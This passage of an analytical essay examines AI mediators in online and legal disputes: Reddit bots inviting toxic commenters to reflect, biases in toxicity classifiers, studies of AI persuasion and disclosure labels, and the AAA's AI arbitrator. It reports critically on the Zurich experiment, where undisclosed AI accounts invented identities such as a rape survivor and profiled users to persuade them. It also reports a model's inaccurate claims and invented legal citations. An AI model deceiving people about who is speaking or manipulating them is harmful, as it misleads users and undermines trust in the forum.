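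Human replies to hateful comments have had similar results. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) describes a University of Southern California study in which such replies did not change users' behaviour in hate-based subreddits unless the replies were hostile, an approach a mediator could hardly adopt.

The Reddit result doesn't show that a current model would fail to change anyone's conduct, because the bots ran on GPT-3.5 and, later, GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment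 and 19.7 in the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI outperformed professional canvassers, including at getting people to give real money to charity.

Getting Reddit users to change their behavior would still be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to talk to the model, then asked them at the end of the conversation to sign a petition, which takes a minute. A Reddit user would have to hold back every time somebody provoked them, for weeks, with no bot present.

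The petition experiments also give a better reason to distrust agreeable conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed people's opinions and how much it increased signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. If the same holds for insults, a developer who refines a bot until users agree with it may not make those users any less likely to insult people.

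The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A bot might likewise do more for people who already want to stop insulting others than for people who see nothing wrong with it. It could perhaps help the first group plan what to do the next time a thread turns nasty. Foote and colleagues suggest asking for commitments and sending follow-up messages, which their single conversations didn't include.

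### Consent and the interests of other users

These conversations mostly weren't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because people had to consent by replying "yes" before the bot would talk to them, and they could stop at any time. They also knew it was a bot, unlike the people in the covert experiment on r/changemyview.

Users were under some pressure to consent. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, which describes the experiment's software, says the bot had moderator access and sent its invitations as a moderator. It recommends this channel because users are more likely to see the messages and less likely to report them as spam. But an invitation from moderators, who can ban users, is also harder to ignore than one from a stranger. Still, 88% of those invited did not agree to take part, so most evidently didn't feel obliged to.

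Foote and colleagues suggest that users who talk to a bot in good faith could have a ban or suspension lifted. Some banned users would welcome the chance. But it would give everyone a strong reason to accept the conversation and act remorseful, and the experiment provides no evidence that a moderator could tell who was sincere.

A subreddit could also justify the bots as protecting other users, which would not be paternalistic. But the comments had already been removed, so the bots could protect other users only by preventing future ones, and the experiment found no sign that they did. A subreddit that wanted to send these particular bots to everyone it moderates would have to argue that they benefit the people who receive them, and that argument is open to the charge of paternalism.

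The second-wave prompt told the model to help users consider whether behaving differently could make "themselves and others" happier. Moderators have a legitimate interest in reducing abuse, but whether a user would be happier being politer is largely for that user to decide. Shiffrin's broader account of paternalism fits this part of the prompt better than Dworkin's does.

One participant accused the bot of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns" and wrote that its makers would be "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech". This is an exaggeration, since the participant had agreed to the conversation and could leave it. But it does identify a difference between the bot and a moderator. A moderator who deletes a comment enforces a rule about what people may post, and the author can go on thinking the comment was fair. A bot that asks why the author wrote it, and keeps going until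 they see the problem, is trying to change the author's mind, and people can reasonably object to that even if they accept the forum's rules.

### Does a friendlier bot remove the objection?

Some participants objected mainly to the bots' tone, which they found condescending. One asked whether "the actual purpose of this bot" was to annoy them. A more casual tone is a good way to address that complaint, and it may also make the conversation more pleasant for someone who wants to talk about a bad habit.

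Others complained, correctly, that the bot didn't know enough to judge them. The first-wave bots received the removed comment but not the thread around it. If Ines had received an invitation over "clueless hack", the bot would have known nothing about Marek's guide or the fire in her garage unless she told it. Even then, it would have been instructed to help her understand why her comment was inappropriate. It had no instruction to consider whether the moderator had been wrong or whether Marek had behaved worse.

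The second-wave bots avoided this problem by no longer mentioning the comment. The model's instructions still stated that the user had posted toxic comments, but the invitation left this out. A first-wave user could reply that the bot had misunderstood a joke, while a second-wave user might have a friendly chat about online behaviour without realising they had been accused of anything. Hostility would probably fall whether the bot had become fairer or had just given people less to argue with.

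The second-wave conversations weren't secret manipulation, because the invitation linked to information about the study and the opening message stated that the bot was designed to help people think about better ways to communicate online. But someone could read that message without learning why they in particular had received it, which is the part that needs defending on the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

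A bot could be friendly and still be open about its judgment. It could show Ines the comment, explain that a moderator had removed it and that a program had scored it as toxic, and ask what it was missing. If she described the fire, it could accept that her warning was sound and talk only about the insult. Fewer people might stay calm with such a bot, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would, because the second wave both changed the tone and dropped the comment. A version that changed only the tone would have separated the two effects.

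Foote and colleagues suggest giving future bots more context, such as a user's recent comments and the communities they belong to. This would help a bot tailor its approach, but it wouldn't address the participants' complaint that the bot didn't know what the other person had said. For Ines's quarrel with Marek, a bot would get more useful context from the three posts before hers than from a record of her habits. The researchers also suggest conversations between users and the people they insulted, which would come closer to addressing the complaint and make the process more like mediation.

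### Errors in the toxicity scores

Perspective scores a short piece of text without using information about who wrote it or what it replies to. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They explain that a score of 0.7 doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it, and that researchers often chose thresholds like this without much justification.

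In a random sample of ten comments that met both of the experiment's criteria, most are plainly abusive or crude, but two seem to give little reason to rehabilitate their authors. One, which scored 0.91, reads, "I taught mine 'fuck off' and they do, indeed, fuck off", and is apparently a joke about a pet. The other, which scored 0.83, calls politicians stupid and argues that people should get opportunities on merit.

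Requiring a removal as well as a high score was a sensible safeguard, and it must have excluded many harmless comments. It works best when a person removed the comment. If an automatic filter removed it for containing a swear word, a high score for the same word adds little evidence that the comment was harmful. The joke about the pet would have exceeded even the stricter threshold of 0.85.

Scorers like Perspective also misjudge some people's English more often than others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises research in which classifiers labelled African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for this dialect were closer to white annotators' views of it. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*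 (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) still found bias against the dialect's expressions in most of the scoring tools it tested.

The errors about India may matter more here, because 370 of the 893 participants came from the two Indian subreddits. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 for toxicity and "You are a Californian!" only 0.17. A sentence containing a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, while the English equivalent scored 0.97. With scores like these, two people could insult each other equally badly in the same thread and only the one writing in English would be invited to reflect.

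Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without clear notice, so those exact scores may not have applied by 2023. Foote and colleagues don't break down their invitations by dialect or language, and nobody knows how many people the bot approached by mistake. A few errors may cancel out when a researcher counts toxic comments across a million posts, but that doesn't help a person who receives a message about their "toxic content" because of how they speak.

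The experiment also used Perspective to measure whether people had changed. Someone who stopped insulting strangers but kept swearing among friends might barely have lowered their average score, so this measure could have missed some improvement. However, removals and suspensions didn't change significantly either.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The alternatives also have problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was trained on data Jigsaw released, and that its documentation warns it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it.

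Newer "guard" models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, let the operator write the definition of harm as an instruction. This could help a subreddit where friendly swearing is normal. But whoever writes the instruction decides what counts as toxic, and users may never see the definition.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a safety-software company, tested three guard models from two other families on hateful statements and harmless look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate speech to criticise it. The models flagged 26% to 61% of the harmless English cases. In Hindi written in Latin letters, which is common online, all three were close to chance at telling hateful statements from harmless ones. The larger models did much better than the smallest in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly any better in this form of Hindi or in Arabic. The test is somewhat unfair because the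 models' developers built them to screen requests to AI systems rather than forum comments, but a subreddit that adopted one to choose whom to correct would be using it in much the same way as the test did.

A general-purpose model that read the whole thread would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that its verdict could depend on how the software presented the dispute. A moderator could also have read each comment in its thread before a bot wrote to its author, since the seven subreddits together sent an average of about 30 invitations a day.

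## The covert persuasion experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran bots on r/changemyview that took one side of an argument, tried to win it and never told anyone that they were machines. A mediator has a different aim but could use the same methods. It could post from an account that looks human, study a disputant's history and send the reply that seems most likely to work. The experiment is the best-documented case of undisclosed, tailored AI messages among people arguing online.

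### How the bots worked

Members of r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million users, post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards the commenter a *delta*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. The software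 generated sixteen candidate replies for each post, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner before an account posted it, usually about fifteen minutes after the original post.

In the instructions for the guessing step, the researchers told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* explains that nobody had asked the users for consent.

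Many of the bots invented a life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. About 43% claimed a first-person identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model classified the comments, and the researchers checked only 100 of its decisions about identity, so the figures are approximate, but invented identities were too common to be a few slips that the human reviewer had missed.

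### What the deltas show

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

According to the draft, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. The figure for people is based on everyone who replied directly to a post, including those who wrote one hasty sentence. In the draft's analysis, the bots' personalised replies also did better than about 99% of regular commenters.

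Guessing people's traits, the part of the experiment that most invaded their privacy, made little or no measurable difference to the bots' success. The success rates of personalised and generic replies differed by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The bots had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the analysis covers only 478 because it excludes posts that were later deleted. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. By a rough calculation, even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the bots would have earned one on 6% to 7% of posts, still about twice the human rate. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, also object that the study didn't control for trolls or other bots, which may have awarded some of the deltas.

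A delta can also mark a small change. In the draft's example, about whether teachers of scarce subjects should earn more, the poster gives a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. Nobody checked later whether the posters' new views lasted. The posters had also asked for counter-arguments, unlike Ines and Marek in their quarrel over the battery guide.

Because the researchers never published a full paper, outsiders can't check most of this. The released comments aren't labeled by experimental condition, so nobody can tell from them whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive.

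### Advice, complaint and withdrawal

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the planned study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

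The researchers broke at least two rules: the subreddit's ban on undisclosed AI comments and Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. They contacted the moderators only in March 2025, after finishing data collection. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and told the community on 26 April. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review.

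At first the university largely defended the study, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, it said the project gave important insights, the risks were "minimal" and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers had apologised, agreed not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

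The university promised an investigation and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments of this kind. As of late 2026, neither the result of the investigation nor the outcome of Reddit's demands seems to be public. Reddit says it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward and has since improved its detection tools. According to the draft, however, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from AI.

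### Did the experiment have to be secret?

The researchers argued that people on the forum ask to have their views challenged, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test how people respond to AI in realistic conditions. Someone running a propaganda campaign would be unlikely to disclose the bots, and paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently.

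The researchers also said they had checked every comment and none advocated a harmful position. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that one bot argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview with the bioethicist Samia Hurst, gives a useful standard for judging the defence. Hurst accepts that researchers can sometimes do without consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the research takes place inside a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, in this case the moderators. Hurst thought that the invented trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk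 category, though she admitted that she might not have predicted this.

The need for realism might justify hiding that a model wrote the comments, but it is a weaker excuse for the invented biographies. Although real propagandists would use them too, the researchers didn't compare comments that had them with comments that didn't. They therefore deceived people about rape and race without learning how much this added to the comments' persuasiveness.

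Other researchers have found ways to get consent. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that the chatbot they were talking to was human, but recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and received corrections to any false claims before they left. The Zurich researchers did have a point about realism, since neither design reproduces ordinary discussion on Reddit.

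Critics also worried about the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) added that the bots had misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated. One of the researchers behind the experiment reported dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025).

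A secret AI mediator would damage trust in a similar way. If Ines learned that a sympathetic fellow member was actually the forum's software, she might reasonably doubt the other sympathetic members too.

### Persuasion by quantity of facts

Larger studies with consenting participants support the draft's finding that AI is persuasive and that personalisation matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased its effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average. The most effective strategy they tried was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive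 as it could.

The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

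The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. A typical conversation in these experiments lasted nine minutes, and nobody can check 25 claims in that time. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is hard to apply when a model makes many plausible claims and a third of them are wrong, because people could in principle inspect the claims but don't have time to do so during the conversation.

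In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, newer models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, and gave the debaters extra coaching. Without the limit, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. The Zurich bots' comments were also fairly long, with a median of 226.

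An AI mediator shouldn't need to win an argument, but it could develop the same habit. Suppose the forum's model answers Ines with twenty statements about cell chemistry, several of them wrong. She might stop arguing because she can't keep up. She could answer a short message with one question much more easily, and the forum could cap the length of the model's messages.

AI persuasion may be much weaker outside experiments. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no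 evidence that AI has been as persuasive in the real world as in studies.

This is reassuring about chatbots that drop a political remark into an unrelated conversation, but less so about mediators, whose job is to discuss the dispute itself. Kalla's result also suggests that secrecy doesn't make an argument more persuasive. The main objection to secret persuasion, which holds even if the persuasion fails, is that it denies people the chance to decide how far to trust the speaker.

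### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to do little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written policy messages. They told some people that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

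In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 people in the United Kingdom. The same chatbot argued for a policy in every conversation, and only the label on the screen differed.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
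| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label may have failed because people learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of participants in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. A label would be more informative on a forum, where people expect to meet other people. Gallegos and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, because most of their participants believed what they had been told about the author, and still found no significant difference. But they used single messages that participants could not reply to.

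Knowing that they are talking to an AI might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. If Ines feels the same way, she may not challenge a mistake about the batteries made by a mediator that is labelled as an AI.

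In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the longer notice stated which position the chatbot would argue for and how, and quoted its instruction to hide its goal. People who saw this notice argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment can't show which part of the notice made the difference. People might also be less wary of a mediator's aim of calming a thread than of a political campaign's aim. Still, a forum that wants to leave its members free to resist should tell them what the mediator is trying to get them to do, as well as what it is.

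### Three messages to Ines

We can test the accounts of manipulation from the start on three messages that the bicycle forum might send Ines about her quarrel with Marek.

The first is disclosed and truthful: "I'm an automated mediator that this forum uses to calm arguments. You've warned that mismatched cells can catch fire, and Marek hasn't said how he tested his. Would you ask him without calling him a hack?"

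The second opens with the same sentence but uses feigned sympathy: "I felt sick when I read about your garage, and I've been worrying about you all evening. Please let this go for tonight."

The third repeats the first word for word but leaves out the opening sentence, and it comes from an account that looks like any other member's.

| Is it manipulative? | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Making someone's beliefs or feelings fit the facts worse (Noggle) | Indifference to showing reasons (Klenk) |
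|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and truthful | No, unless it uses a profile she can't see | No, if the senders think the question deserves her attention | Only if they chose the wording purely for its effect |
| Disclosed, with feigned sympathy | Only if she doesn't see through it | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed | Yes | Yes, about who is speaking | No, if they wrote it to show her reasons |

The hidden-influence account applies most clearly to the undisclosed message. Ines would take it as another rider's independent opinion, and give it weight for that reason, when it is really the forum's attempt to quieten her. The account is harder to apply to the feigned sympathy, because she can see from the label that a machine is speaking and what it is for, so in a sense nothing is hidden. But she may respond to the kindness before she thinks about where it came from, much as people did with the labelled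 flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Noggle's account better explains what is wrong with the sympathy. Nobody spent the evening worrying about Ines, and the message's designers know it, so they are trying to give her a false belief. Labelling the message doesn't change this, nor does the fact that a quiet night might do her good. A plain "I'm sorry about your garage" is more defensible, because people read it as a courtesy, much as they would in a letter from an insurance company. A developer who sincerely believed that the model had feelings would also be harder to accuse.

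The appeal to sympathy is also manipulative on Klenk's account, since a machine's distress gives Ines no reason to stop warning people about a fire hazard. The undisclosed message may not be. If the senders wrote it to draw her attention to the untested cells, they did care about giving her a reason. Most people would still say that the forum wronged her by posing as a member. That suggests either that Klenk's account is incomplete or that deceiving people about who is speaking can be wrong without being manipulative.

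Jaidka and Ahmed instead define manipulation as triggering predictable mental shortcuts. This definition fits the Zurich bots' vivid personal stories, but it could also apply to an honest mediator. If the model reminded Marek of the fire in Ines's garage to make the danger seem more likely, it would be relying on one memorable case, even though the case is real and he ought to consider it.

The bot that posed as a survivor of statutory rape looks manipulative on all three of the main accounts. It concealed that it was a bot and gave readers false beliefs about who was speaking. Its reply had also been selected in a tournament, and if the judge chose the most persuasive reply, nobody checked whether the story gave the poster a good reason to change their mind.

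With a label, the poster would have known that a machine wrote the comment, but not that another model had guessed their ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Labelling the forum's messages would remove the main objection to the third, but the second would still be false.

A better test is whether the message would still work if Ines had read the instructions behind it. A message based on "Ask about the untested cells" probably would, because the question is good whoever asks it, but one based on "Express distress so that she stops posting" probably wouldn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that notices like theirs depend on what the operator chooses to report, so Ines would also need a way to know that the forum had shown her the real instructions.

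## Who answers when an AI mediator is wrong

The bicycle forum's mediator can still be wrong even if the forum labels it honestly. It might make a factual error, such as telling Marek that cells of different makes are safe together as long as their voltages match. It might judge someone unfairly, such as by writing in the thread that Ines started the quarrel, when that is at best partly true. Or it might encourage her to meet a member who has been threatening her, which could do serious harm even if everything in the message were true.

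A public correction would fix the claim about voltages if someone who knows about cells noticed the error. Nobody can look up who started a quarrel, so Ines would want a person to judge that question from scratch. If the meeting ended badly, she would want compensation.

She could blame the developer, who trained the model, or the forum, which chose it, wrote its instructions and let it post. If a human reviewer approved the message, that person had the last chance to stop it. Disputants who agreed to use a system also accept some of the risk, though Ines and Marek never agreed to use one. The developer can blame the forum's instructions, the forum can blame the model, and the reviewer can cite the hundreds of other messages waiting for approval.

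Some of the most detailed rules on this come from a system that decides disputes instead of mediating them.

### An AI arbitrator for small construction disputes

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations across the United States, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes it as limited to cases with two parties and no live witnesses. In such a case, a subcontractor might claim $18,000 for plastering and the main contractor reply that the work was defective.

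Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 to file, and the other side has ten business days to respond. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and both sides can comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. The award is binding unless the parties chose an advisory one at the start.

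Before seeing the finished draft, the human arbitrator reviews the case summaries and the parties' comments and confirms how the software should structure its legal analysis, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The software also picks its supervising arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias, in which case the association removes that arbitrator and the software picks another.

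QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, helped build the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Its standard of fairness therefore comes largely from past arbitrators. This is easier to defend than a standard drafted by other models, because those arbitrators had authority to decide real cases. But if they tended to believe whichever side had better paperwork, the software may have learned to do the same, which would favour large contractors because they usually keep better records than small ones.

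Both sides must agree to use the system, either in their contract or once a dispute arises. An older contract that only names the association's rules doesn't count as agreement. This is much better consent than most disputants in the earlier cases gave. However, a small subcontractor offered a large builder's standard contract might have little real choice.

The need for two signatures has also limited the system's use. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had issued no awards by March 2026, partly for this reason. In May it was still limited to construction claims of up to $25,000, so the filing cost was at least a tenth of the amount in dispute. The association has since opened it to commercial cases, and in May it planned to add disputes between health insurers and medical providers next.

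The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time on its *AI Arbitrator* page. Before the launch, it reported similar figures from early testing, so the advertised savings may not describe completed cases.

In March 2026 the association also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based only on that party's submissions. This could stop someone from pursuing a hopeless claim. But the software has only one side's account, as models do when given posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and a contractor who wins a simulation may be less willing to settle.

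### Does the human decide or approve?

The association says on its page that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome, but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. These descriptions are consistent if the arbitrator thinks the case through independently, but not if the arbitrator just reads a persuasive draft and signs it.

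*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It may explain why the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment deferred to GPT-4's labels. Arbitrators have more expertise than those crowdworkers, are trained to review the software's output, and put their names to the result. But they may be short of time, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, with extensions only in unusual circumstances.

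The more thoroughly an arbitrator checks the draft, the less money the software saves. An arbitrator who read every exhibit and worked out the answer alone would catch more mistakes, but would also do most of the work the software is supposed to save. The review will probably work best for factual errors, since an arbitrator can check a date in the draft against the invoice. But if the draft gives too little weight to the plasterer's photographs, that may seem like a reasonable view of the evidence, particularly to an arbitrator who hasn't yet formed their own.

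The parties can't help much at this stage. They can correct the summaries, but they never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the software understood the plasterer's case but weighed it badly, the plasterer wouldn't find out until the final award. After that, the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award after concluding that he had probably handed over part of his decision to AI without the parties' agreement. It told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. An operator of residential care facilities had claimed back pay from a Montreal health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* describes how the award rested on legal writings and cases that didn't exist or were about something else. Apart from authorities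 the parties had supplied, these were the only ones he cited to support his legal analysis. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

The claimants had also argued that the arbitrator was wrong to enforce a contractual deadline shorter than the three years allowed by Quebec law. The court refused to annul the award on that ground because it can't review whether an arbitrator interpreted the law correctly. If the citations had been real, the same decision would probably have stood. The claimants got a remedy because the AI's invented citations made its use obvious, and newer models invent fewer cases. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without such a glaring mistake.

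Users of the AI arbitrator agree in advance that software will write a draft, unlike the parties in Quebec, who had chosen a particular person to decide. Arbitration Matters suggests that this consent would leave very little room to challenge an award. Two law-firm partners writing in Law360 (2025) expect some challenges to focus on whether the human exercised independent judgment, and think courts will be more comfortable with a clear record of human oversight.

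A losing party may struggle to get that record. Under the association's rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. The plasterer might therefore have to prove, without seeing the draft, that the arbitrator changed nothing in it.

The association could test its arbitrators without reopening any awards. It could give them practice cases in which the draft contains planted mistakes, some factual and some in how it weighs the evidence, and publish how many they catch. It could also have some arbitrators write down a provisional result before they see the draft. Publishing how often arbitrators change a draft would be less useful, because a low rate could mean excellent drafts or careless reading.

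Experience alone may not make reviewers more careful. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. They may have learned that it deserves their trust, or people who already trusted it may have adopted it sooner. Either way, a reviewer who trusts the software more has less reason to reread the invoices.

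### Responsible but not liable

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for catching the software's mistakes and putting them right. Under the rules, though, neither the arbitrator nor the association can be held liable for any act or omission connected to the case. The arbitrator has a duty to get it right, but if the arbitrator neglects that duty, the plasterer can't recover the $18,000 from anyone.

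The clause doesn't mention McKinsey or the company that made the underlying model. A losing party could try to sue them, but would probably have no contract with either and little way to find out what part the software played.

This protection is normal in arbitration. American judges have immunity so that losing parties can't punish them with lawsuits, and the law often extends it to arbitrators. The 2000 version of a uniform arbitration act protects arbitration organisations as well as individual arbitrators. According to ICCA, an international arbitration body, 22 states and the District of Columbia have adopted that version. Thirteen other states have adopted the 1955 version, which has no immunity provision.

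Some mediators have similar protection. In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), a litigant sued a lawyer whom a court had appointed to help settle his case, claiming that the lawyer's conduct had forced him into a poor settlement. A federal appeals court held that the lawyer had absolute immunity for official acts, as a judge does. Mediators whom the parties hire privately can't always rely on this immunity, so many limit their liability by contract. Susskind, by contrast, thought the people mediators affect should be able to sue them.

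The usual argument for immunity is that a mediator who fears a lawsuit will avoid difficult cases and give way to whichever side is more likely to sue. This applies less well to a company running software, which can insure itself and spread the cost of a mistake over thousands of disputes. A successful claim also gives the company a reason to fix the fault for everyone. Court-appointed mediators work under a judge who can remove them, but only the forum itself can remove its bot.

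At least one tribunal has held a company responsible for its customer service chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. This was wrong, as another page of the airline's website made clear. The airline refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", found that the airline had been negligent, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

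*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to a mediator that gets a fact wrong. If a marketplace's mediator tells a buyer that the deadline for returning a jersey is 60 days when it is 30, the buyer can show a false statement, reasonable reliance on it and a loss. Marek might have a similar claim if he relied on the forum's advice about voltages and his garage burned down, though the forum would point to its terms of use and the fact that he paid nothing.

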